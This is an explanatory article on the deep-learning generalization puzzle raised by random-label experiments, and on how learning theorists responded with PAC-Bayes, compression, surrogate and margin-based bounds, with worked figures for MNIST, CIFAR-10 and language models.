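# The "Rethinking Generalization" puzzle and how learning theorists responded

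## What did the random-label experiments show, and why did they make the classical bounds useless?

Generalization is a trained model's ability to make correct predictions on data it was not trained on. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that tries to guarantee this in advance. By the mid-2010s, neural networks with far more adjustable weights than training examples worked very well on new images, but the standard theorems gave no reason to expect this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on randomly chosen labels, and the networks learned those labels perfectly.

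### What a bound guarantees

A typical task is to sort the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as airplane, cat and ship. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A model is a function from images to labels. Its training error is the fraction of training images it misclassifies, and its test error is the same fraction on new images. The generalization gap is the difference between the two errors. The theory assumes that training images and new images are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, which can be unknown.

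For a single function, chosen before anyone looks at the data, the gap is easy to control. With $m$ training examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, test error exceeds training error by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$. For 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$ that is 0.7 percentage points. Training spoils the calculation, because it picks a function precisely for doing well on those examples. The classical remedy is to control the gap for every function in the hypothesis class (the set of all functions the method could return, such as every setting of a network's weights) at the same time. This property is called uniform convergence, and the price of it grows with the class. For a finite class of $N$ functions the term becomes

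$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A generalization bound is a theorem that, with high probability over the training sample, test error is at most training error plus a computable term. For a network with 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits each and 50,000 training images, that term is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. The bound is therefore vacuous, meaning that it allows an error of 100% or more.

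Theorists already knew before 2016 that counting weights could not explain why an overparameterized network (one with more weights than training examples) generalizes. They could reply that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps on small batches of examples, perhaps reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the functions the network can represent. If the size of that part, the network's "effective capacity", were small, a classical bound applied to it might still explain generalization. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, present the random-label result as evidence against this reply in particular, and that reading seems right.

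### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues adapted the randomization tests of classical statistics. They took networks and training settings that worked on the real data, replaced every label in a copy of the training set with one drawn at random, and trained again without changing the architecture, optimizer or learning-rate schedule. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "airplane", and it kept that label throughout training.

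"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" reports experiments on CIFAR-10 with scaled-down versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which scan an image with small filters. It also covers two multilayer perceptrons, plainer networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, and a version of Inception without batch normalization, an operation that rescales the signals inside the network during training. The results below are for training without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. Every network in the table reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

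| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception, no batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
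| Perceptron, one hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on this task, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that carries over to new images. Yet fitting those labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. In the table, the gap between training and test accuracy on true labels ranges from 14 points for Inception to 49 for the smallest perceptron, while on random labels all five gaps lie between 88 and 91. The ability to memorize therefore doesn't distinguish architectures that generalize well from those that generalize less well.

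The group then damaged the data in other ways. They applied one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, then a separate shuffle to each image, then replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training set, and the loss began to fall sooner on noise and individually shuffled images than on natural images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suspected that arbitrary labels are easier to fit to noise images because those images lie further apart than, say, two photographs of cats. They also corrupted each label with a probability ranging from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set at every level, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as that probability rose. At the middle levels, then, the same network learned the remaining real pattern and memorized the exceptions.

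ImageNet is a much larger dataset, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The full-sized Inception V3 network fitted 95.20% of its random labels without any tuning for the new task. Its accuracy on test images was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Later measurements make this memorization look less extraordinary. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits. The amount the models stored grew in proportion to their size, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per weight. A full set of random CIFAR-10 labels contains about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each weight in the small Inception network. If convolutional networks can store information at a similar rate, memorizing the labels left most of that network's capacity unused.

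A recent rerun of the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD reaches only a narrow set of functions. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels from different random starting weights. As training went on, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but they disagreed more and more on unseen images, each with growing confidence. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either set. The same images and random labels therefore led to many different functions, depending on the starting weights.

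### Switching off the regularizers

Regularization techniques discourage complicated solutions. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout disables randomly chosen units during training, and data augmentation trains the network on cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images. If a network generalizes only because of these techniques, the size of the unregularized function class is irrelevant, so Zhang and colleagues turned them off.

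On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network's test accuracy was 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay, 86.03% with weight decay alone, and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84% with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout to 59.80% with none of them. Augmentation alone brought it back to 72.95%. The 18-point drop matters in practice, but 59.80% is still about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing. Removing batch normalization lowered the small Inception network's accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Stopping training early might have added about 3 points for the unregularized network on ImageNet, but it added nothing on CIFAR-10.

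The experiments also tested whether regularization prevents memorization, and mostly it did not. With weight decay at its default strength, the small Inception network and the three-layer perceptron still fitted 100% of CIFAR-10's random labels, and the one-layer perceptron fitted 99.21%. With random cropping, Inception fitted 99.93%, although this required a different decay setting and more passes over the data. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with dropout and weight decay fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

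AlexNet was the exception, because it failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay. For that one combination, the regularizer may meaningfully limit what the network can learn. But weight decay cannot be the reason AlexNet generalizes, because AlexNet scored 76.07% without it and 77.36% with it. The group concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a small generalization gap.

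### The argument against label-blind guarantees

These results show that the classical bounds fail, and the argument applies to any bound whose extra term, $C$, depends on the architecture, the training method, the number of examples and perhaps the images, but not on the labels or the trained weights.

1. Such a bound holds for every distribution of labelled images. One of these distributions pairs each natural image with a uniformly random label.
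2. On data from that distribution the small Inception network has a training error of 0 and a test error of about 90%. Since the bound holds there, $C$ must be at least about 0.90.
3. Nothing that goes into $C$ changes when the true labels return, so $C$ is still at least 0.90.
4. For the network trained on true labels, the bound therefore certifies a test error of 90% at best. The measured test error is 14.25%.

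Guessing on ten classes gives an error of 90%, so some authors use "vacuous" slightly more broadly than here, for any bound that permits an error no better than guessing. A cleverer proof cannot help, because step 2 is a measurement. If $C$ does not depend on the labels, it must be at least as large as the 90-point gap measured on random labels. Bounds based on three classical quantities fail by this argument, each in a different way.

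**Rademacher complexity** measures how well, on average, the best function in a class matches random labels on given inputs. For a class $H$ of functions with values $+1$ and $-1$, and inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, it is

$$\hat{R}_m(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\,\sup_{h\in H}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a fair coin. A class that matches every coin-toss labelling has complexity 1. The corresponding bound is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

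$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \hat{R}_m(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The definition almost describes the random-label test, so the test's results apply directly to the bound. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) report results for the two-label case. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. On random labels, the network reached a training error of 0.7%, which corresponds to an average match of 0.986. With that value, $\delta = 0.05$ and the training error of 0.1% on true labels, the bound guarantees only that the test error is at most 100.4%, while the measured test error was 1.8%.

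**VC dimension**, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. Up to constants, the gap is at most $\sqrt{(V\ln m + \ln(1/\delta))/m}$ for a class of VC dimension $V$, so the bound is useful only when there are many more examples than $V$. This condition is hard to meet for neural networks. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that for networks of ReLU units (which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) with $W$ weights and $L$ layers, the largest possible VC dimension grows roughly as $WL\log W$.

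The VC dimension is usually at least the number of weights, and even a small network can have more weights than training images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a first layer of 72 units has $784 \times 72 = 56{,}448$ weights, compared with 55,000 training images. For the layer of 600 units, with about 471,000 weights, Dziugaite and Roy give 26 million as the best known upper limit on the VC dimension. With that figure, the formula allows a gap of about 72, or 7,200 percentage points. The true VC dimension may be lower, but even if we use the number of weights instead, the formula allows a gap of nearly 10.

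These figures describe the whole class, but the random-label test extends the problem to the functions in it that SGD can reach. Success on randomly drawn labels suggests that training would succeed on more than half of all possible two-way labellings of the $m$ images. If so, the Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that the reachable functions have VC dimension at least $m/2$, which makes the bound vacuous for them too.

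**Uniform stability** bounds the generalization gap without referring to the class. It is a limit, valid for every dataset, on how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss on any example. If the limit is $\beta$, the expected gap is at most $\beta$. But the limit must hold even for mislabeled datasets, such as one in which the label of a single image has been changed from "dog" to "airplane". A network that fits whatever labels it receives will call the image a dog after training on the original set and an airplane after training on the altered one. Its error on the example (image, "dog") goes from 0 to 1, so $\beta$ is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

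Zhang and colleagues connect this with an earlier stability analysis of SGD by Hardt, Recht and Singer, which for networks applies only when SGD makes very few passes over the data. The argument does not rule out weaker notions of stability, which average over the actual data instead of taking the worst case. But the weakest of these is equivalent to the generalization gap itself, so anyone who uses it still has to show by other means that the gap is small.

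### A small network that can fit anything

"Rethinking Generalization" also includes a theorem showing how few weights are enough to memorize a dataset. For any $m$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions, a two-layer ReLU network with $2m + d$ weights can produce any labels on those points.

The proof is constructive. The network computes

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m w_j \max(\langle a, x\rangle - b_j,\ 0),$$

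with one direction $a$ (that is $d$ weights), $m$ thresholds $b_j$ and $m$ output weights $w_j$. Choose $a$ so that the points land at different places along a line, and number them from left to right. Put one threshold just to the left of each point. Hidden unit $j$ then responds to point $j$ and to everything on its right, and outputs zero on everything to its left. Now set the output weights in order. The weight $w_1$ makes the first point come out right, and $w_2$ corrects the second without disturbing the first, and so on to the end. In matrix terms, the table of unit responses is lower triangular with positive numbers on its diagonal, so the equations for the $w_j$ always have a solution.

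For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the theorem's network has 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table. This comparison slightly overstates the theorem's relevance to the tested networks, because its construction needs a hidden layer of 50,000 units, one per training image, while the perceptrons had layers of 512. A deeper version can be narrower, but at a width near 512 it would need roughly a hundred layers. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. The experiments had to establish that the tested networks can memorize and that SGD finds the weights to do it.

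### What the argument leaves open

As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theorems of statistical learning theory remain true despite these results, but their conditions don't hold for these networks. A guarantee that covers all distributions requires a small hypothesis class. A method with a larger class may still do well on the distributions that occur in practice, such as natural photographs with correct labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues also note that related evidence existed before 2016. Neyshabur and colleagues had already reported that test error keeps falling as networks grow past the size needed for zero training error.

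A bound can avoid this problem if its extra term $C$ depends on the labels or on the trained weights. $C$ can then be large after training on random labels and small after training on true ones, so step 3 of the argument no longer holds. Some bounds have such a term, often based in part on the margin, which is the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest score of any other. According to *Generalization bounds via distillation* (2021), random labels have become a standard sanity check for new bounds, and randomizing only 25% of them visibly shrinks the margins. Bounds of this kind still use Rademacher complexity, but they apply it to a smaller class of functions, determined by the size of the trained weights.

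A term can pass the check by reacting to random labels and still be far too large on true ones. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) also proved a theoretical limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, which covers any estimate of test error that uses only the hypothesis class, the training set (labels included) and the trained function. If the class has VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, every such estimate is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of training algorithm and data distribution. A bound can still be close to the truth for a particular method on a particular kind of data, but it must then rely partly on an assumption about the method or the data.

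Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) returned to the subject in a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery with *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They reprinted the experiments and surveyed later work on tighter bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with randomly drawn weights, and which solutions SGD tends to find among those that fit equally well, a question their own results on linear models had raised. They credited this work with significant progress but judged that a full mathematical account "remains challenging". They also put more weight on a point that had been easy to miss in 2016. Training drove the error to zero about as readily on random labels as on true ones, so whatever makes these networks easy to train cannot be what makes them generalize. A proof that SGD always finds a perfect fit would therefore not explain the 14-point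 gap.

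## Can a bound for a large network say anything useful?

If a bound can depend on the trained weights, the obvious quantity to use is their size. Many theorists believed that such bounds explained generalization, at least qualitatively. Dziugaite and Roy computed one of the best while SGD trained their 600-unit digit classifier, and it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass over the data. Penalizing large weights helped only when the penalty was strong enough to leave a training error of 20% or more, and even then the bound was no better than guessing.

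They then tried a different kind of theorem, which applies to a distribution of networks around the trained one. On the same two-class MNIST task, its upper bounds on test error ranged from 16% to 22%. As far as they knew, nobody had previously computed a nonvacuous bound for a trained, overparameterized network.

### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a stochastic network, which draws its weights afresh from a probability distribution each time it classifies an image. McAllester proved the first such theorems in the late 1990s, and Langford and Seeger sharpened them in 2001 into the version used here. Choose a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every distribution $Q$ over weights then satisfies

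$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(Q)\,\|\,e(Q)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{m-1}.$$

$\hat e(Q)$ is the stochastic network's training error, averaged over its random weights, and $e(Q)$ is its average error on new data. The left side measures how far apart these two errors are, using $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$, which is zero when $q = p$. On the right, the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. It is the average of $\ln (Q(w)/P(w))$ over weights $w$ drawn from $Q$. The term $\ln(m/\delta)$ is only about 15 in these experiments.

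The bound is the largest $e(Q)$ that satisfies the inequality. A simpler bound is $e(Q) \le \hat e(Q) + \sqrt{c/2}$, where $c$ is the right-hand side of the inequality. It is always valid, but it is much looser when the training error is close to zero.

The inequality holds for every $Q$ at once, so one can choose $Q$ after looking at the data. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, which depends instead on how far $Q$ must move from $P$ to fit the data. Fitting random labels may require a much larger move than fitting true ones, so the argument against label-blind bounds doesn't apply here.

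### A cloud of weights around the trained network

In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units by testing how far each weight could move before the training error rose. In a large network, almost any single weight can change without affecting the training error, so this test reveals little. Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent to find a probability distribution over the weights.

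1. Draw the initial weights $w_0$ at random, and let $P$ be a Gaussian centred there, with the same variance $\lambda$ for every weight.
2. Train the network by SGD for 20 passes over the data, until it fits the training set almost perfectly.
3. Let $Q$ be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $w$, with a separate variance $s_i$ for each weight.
4. Adjust $w$, the $s_i$ and $\lambda$ by gradient descent to minimize a smooth version of the bound (training loss plus the square-root penalty), using a fresh random draw from $Q$ at each of 200,000 steps.
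5. Estimate the cloud's training error from 150,000 draws, add a small allowance for sampling error, and solve the exact inequality.

Step 4 can tune $\lambda$, even though $P$ must not depend on the data, if we restrict $\lambda$ to a grid of values fixed in advance and require the theorem to hold for all of them. This requirement adds only a few units to the numerator.

For a network with $d$ weights, the divergence between the two Gaussians is

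$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\left[\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{\lambda}+\sum_{i=1}^d\left(\frac{s_i}{\lambda}-1+\ln\frac{\lambda}{s_i}\right)\right].$$

The first term grows with the distance from the initial weights. The sum grows as the cloud narrows, because $\ln(\lambda/s_i)$ increases as $s_i$ shrinks. If a weight hardly affects the training error, the optimizer can return it to its initial value and widen its variance to $\lambda$, so that the weight adds nothing to the bound. A solution in the middle of a broad region of good weights therefore gets a smaller bound than one where every weight must be set precisely.

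Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed an earlier form of this idea in 1997. They argued that networks at "flat minima", where the training error stays low in every direction, should generalize well because a few digits per weight are enough to describe them. The KL divergence measures this description length exactly. It is the average number of bits needed to send a draw from $Q$ to someone who already knows $P$, minus the bits saved because any draw from $Q$ will do. For the 600-unit network, it is about 7,400 bits, or 0.016 bits per weight.

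Centring $P$ on the initial weights rather than on zero also made the bounds much tighter. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its function, so very many weight settings are equivalent. With a prior centred at zero, the KL divergence is larger because the posterior singles out one of them. Random initialization already largely determines the ordering of the units, and SGD seems mostly to preserve it.

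### The numbers on MNIST

In the 600-unit case, the optimized cloud has a training error of 0.028 and a KL divergence of 5,144. Adding the small logarithmic terms to the divergence and dividing by 54,999 gives 0.094. The largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\|p)\le 0.094$ is 0.161, so the stochastic network's test error is at most 16.1%, with 96.5% confidence. Its measured test error was 3.4%. The simpler square-root formula would have given a bound of 24.5%.

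The measured errors of the stochastic networks stayed between 3.2% and 3.5% across six architectures. The bound rose to 22.3% for the largest network, which has 2.4 million weights, five times as many as the network with the smallest bound. Bounds based on VC dimension are many times larger than 100% for all six.

The same method distinguishes learning from memorization, because its bound becomes vacuous when the labels are random. With random labels, the KL divergence of the 600-unit network was 201,131, which is 39 times its value with true labels. The square-root penalty is then 1.352, and an error rate can't exceed 1. Solving the exact inequality instead would still allow an error of about 99%, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

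One objection to the result is that it concerns a different network from the one SGD produced, because the optimizer moved the weights and then added noise. The SGD network's own test error was lower, at 1.8%. On true labels the two remain closely related, since the SGD solution lay closer to the cloud's centre than any of 10,000 random draws from the cloud. On random labels, however, the optimizer moved the weights a long way. Even on true labels, the bound applies to the average error across the cloud and doesn't guarantee the error of any one network in it. The task was also easy, and the bound is about five times the true error.

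A test set is enough to measure how well a network performs. With 10,000 test images, Dziugaite and Roy could already estimate the SGD network's error to within about half a percentage point. The bound is interesting only if it helps explain that error, and it does so only partly. It shows that a broad region of good weights near the starting point is enough for some generalization, but Dziugaite and Roy left open why SGD ends up in such a region when the labels are true. Nagarajan and Kolter later argued that PAC-Bayes bounds fail altogether in some examples.

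### Counting the bits of a compressed network

Description length can also give a bound directly, without a cloud. Take a countable class of functions and assign each function $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before seeing the data. Now apply the bound for a single function to each $h$, but allow it to fail only with probability $\delta P(h)$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ satisfies

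$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}.$$

If all $N$ functions in a finite class get the same probability, this is the finite-class bound again. But the probabilities can also depend on how long each function's description is. If a code gives each function $h$ a string of $\ell(h)$ bits, and no string is the beginning of another, we can set $P(h)=2^{-\ell(h)}$. Then $\ln(1/P(h))=\ell(h)\ln 2$, so a network with a short description has a small penalty even if it belongs to a very large class.

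With 50,000 training images, keeping the penalty to 50 percentage points requires describing the network in about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, while the small Inception network takes up 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. But the formula handles random labels correctly. Any network that has memorized a typical set of random CIFAR-10 labels needs a description about as long as the labels themselves, some 166,000 bits. Its penalty is therefore 107 points, too large for the bound to guarantee anything about test error.

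Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied standard compression methods to trained networks. They deleted most weights, rounded the rest to a short list of values, and encoded what was left. Since the networks tolerated some noise in the remaining weights, a PAC-Bayes argument let them subtract part of the code length. Unlike Dziugaite and Roy, they did not have to retrain the network to minimize the bound, but the guarantee covers only the compressed, noisy version. They also proved, conversely, that if a learning method tends to overfit, there is a limit to how far anyone can compress its output.

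In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks much further by restricting training. They wrote the weights as $\theta = \theta_0 + Aw$, where $\theta_0$ is the random initialization, $A$ is a fixed random matrix, and $w$ has far fewer entries than $\theta$. Training changes only $w$, so only $w$ needs encoding. They rounded its entries to a few learned values and chose the length of $w$ to give the best bound for each task. The table gives upper bounds on test error, in percent, as Lotfi and colleagues list them.

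| Dataset | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed in advance | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten classes | 46 | 11.6 | 1.4 | 90 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.6 | 32.8 | 10.1 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 58.2 | 16.6 | 90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 | 99 |
| ImageNet | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 | 99.9 |

The column with the most impressive bounds explains the least, because its priors are shaped by part of the training data and the theorem covers only what the network learns from the rest. Lotfi and colleagues found that testing such a prior on the remaining data, as on an ordinary validation set, already gave a result about as good as the final bound. They therefore base their explanation on priors fixed in advance. Those bounds got worse when they shuffled the pixels of the images, and better when they started from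 a pretrained network or built the right symmetry into the architecture, in each case because the compressed size changed. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author, has since used such bounds to argue that generalization in deep learning is not mysterious. For ImageNet, however, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 93.5%, which leaves nearly all of the network's success unexplained.

### Language models

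For language models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). This loss has no upper limit, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues published the first nonvacuous bounds for language models. They mixed a small uniform probability into the predictions, which caps the loss, and treated whole documents as the independent examples. Because language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, a nonvacuous bound required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged their performance. Another paper that year bounded the loss token by token instead.

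Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the token-by-token approach in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. For a model with $N$ weights at $b$ bits each, trained on $D$ tokens, the complexity per token is roughly $C = (N/D)\,b\ln 2$. The largest part of their penalty is $C\ln V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, while earlier bounds grew with $\sqrt{C}$. The other parts depend on how much the loss varies between tokens, how the loss is capped, and how much rounding the weights harms the model.

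In their worked example, a model with 3 bits per weight, 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 has a penalty of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats and uniform guessing would give about 11, so the guarantee is far from vacuous. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound for 4-bit versions of the Pythia models, from 70 million weights upwards, on the Pile, the text collection used to train them. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because rounding its weights degraded it too much. Among the others, the bound improved with size.

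This is good evidence that large models can have small generalization gaps, but it bears only indirectly on the original puzzle. These models have 20 training tokens per weight, so they are not overparameterized if each token counts as an example. The bound also covers only new next tokens in contexts from the training text, not entirely new documents. Finzi and colleagues estimated from the loss curves that the information a model stores grows more slowly than its training data. They acknowledge that this estimate shows that complexity is low but does not explain why.

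### Networks left as they are

All the bounds so far apply to a network that has been blurred, rounded or confined to a subspace. One way to bound the original network's error is to use a surrogate, a simpler model with a good bound of its own. The original can be wrong on an image only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so the original's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which they disagree. Measuring that rate requires new images, but they don't need labels.

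Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, used this method on ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Its test error was 5.84%. They obtained a bound of 35.06% with a compressed surrogate, 28.13% with a stochastic one, and 17.36% with one trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest. A norm-based bound for the same network was about $4\times10^{21}$ percent. They also bounded the loss of GPT-2, an early language model, when used to classify Amazon reviews. This guarantee was weak, since the bound was 0.152 out of a maximum possible loss of 0.18, while the measured loss was 0.010.

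The CIFAR-10 figures depend heavily on held-out data. The stochastic surrogate had already learned from 60% or 70% of the training set before the stage of training that the theorem covers. Almost all of its learning happened in that earlier stage, so its KL divergence was only 1.62, compared with 5,144 for Dziugaite and Roy's network.

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) openly rely on held-out data. They split the training set into five parts and, for each part, trained an extra network on the other four. They then classified each left-out image by a vote among the training images with the most similar activations in that network's last hidden layer. Their bound adds up the error of this vote, the vote's disagreement with the extra network, and the extra network's disagreement with the original network on unlabelled images. For ResNet-50, the bound is 12.4%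 on CIFAR-10, where the test error is 4.3%, and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, where the test error is 19.4%. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the bound is 99.3%, which is useless.

The bound involves little more mathematics than a test-set bound, so any explanation has to come from its separate terms. Göring and colleagues tested one of these terms by training networks with a penalty that pushed images of the same class apart in the hidden layers. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy collapsed as the vote got worse. This supports the idea that clustering by class matters for generalization, though the penalty may have affected other things too. How SGD produces the clusters is still unknown.

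In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) bounded the loss of two language models on web text. The bound was 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, and 13.60 for the larger Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97. They too used fresh data after training, and they concede that an ordinary held-out estimate would be tighter. They aimed to connect the error to the number of internal features a model uses.

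### Do the measures track generalization?

If a quantity explains generalization, it should change when test error changes and stay steady when test error does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many published measures don't do this. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and computed the path norm, the measure of weight size used in the bound that Dziugaite and Roy had found vacuous. With SGD, the path norm started near $10^5$ for small training sets. With Adam, another common optimizer, it was around $10^{-1}$ at the same learning rate and returned to $10^5$ or more at a tenfold smaller rate, though the test error barely changed.

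A standard PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it took almost the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. They found that the compressed networks had a large training error, which grew with the size of the training set until it was close to the test error. A good part of the bounds' tightness comes from using a worse network that no longer fits its training data as the original does, which is a serious problem for the claim that the bounds explain interpolating networks. Zhang and Louis also object that the code length hardly changed as the training set grew. That seems less damaging, since a fixed rule needs a description of the same length however many examples illustrate it.

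Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should change with the optimizer when different optimizers find solutions that make different predictions, and object only to large changes in the measure when the predictions stay the same. They prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. On two-class versions of the three datasets, this bound was close to the measured errors and ranked the tasks correctly. It involves no training, so it can't explain why one optimizer beats another or what a network gains by learning new features. But its success suggests that, on simple image tasks, much of the generalization comes from the functions an architecture favours before training.

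## Can uniform convergence explain why trained networks generalize?

Uniform convergence means that training and test error are close for every function in a class. After the random-label experiments, many theorists kept this approach but applied it to smaller classes, limited by the size of the trained weights. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that two of the best-known such bounds could grow with the training set while test error fell. They also constructed problems in which a trained model makes almost no errors, yet even the best two-sided uniform convergence bound allows an error close to 100%.

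### Weight norms and margins

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one of the two bounds, and Neyshabur and colleagues proved a close relative in 2018 with PAC-Bayes methods. For a network with $d$ layers of width $h$ and inputs of length at most $B$, both have the form

$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \hat e_\gamma+O\!\left(\frac{\Lambda\,\Delta}{\gamma}\cdot B\,d\,\sqrt{\frac{h}{m}}\right),$$

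ignoring logarithms. Here $\hat e_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. The spectral norm $\|W_k\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the weights of layer $k$ can stretch a vector, so the product over all layers, $\Lambda=\|W_1\|_2\cdots\|W_d\|_2$, limits how much a small change to an image can change the scores. The factor $\Delta$ measures how far the weights have moved from their initial values $Z_k$. Neyshabur and colleagues use

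$$\Delta=\left(\sum_{k}\left(\|W_k-Z_k\|_F\,/\,\|W_k\|_2\right)^2\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use a different norm, and their version of $\Delta$ cancels the factor $d\sqrt h$.

As Nagarajan explains in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a margin is meaningful only relative to the weight norms. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any predictions. The product of spectral norms also becomes ten times larger, so its ratio to the margin stays the same.

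Because this ratio depends on the trained weights, the argument against label-blind bounds doesn't apply. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but once divided by the norm term, the random-label margins were clearly smaller, which makes the bound larger. The normalized margins were also larger on MNIST, the easier dataset, than on CIFAR-10. The bounds were enormous, but they seemed to be larger when generalization was worse.

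### Bounds that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the bounds improve with more data, as test error does. They used SGD with one example per step to train five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes. To keep the networks comparable, they stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

Test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, while the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$ and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $m$. This growth more than cancelled the $\sqrt m$ in the denominator, so both bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error to less than a third and makes the bounds more than six times larger. The newer bounds therefore scaled worse with data than the old ones based on counting weights, which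 shrink as $1/\sqrt m$ for a fixed network.

Setting $\gamma$ to the median margin instead did not help much. The bounds still grew as $m^{0.48}$, and half of the training examples then counted as errors.

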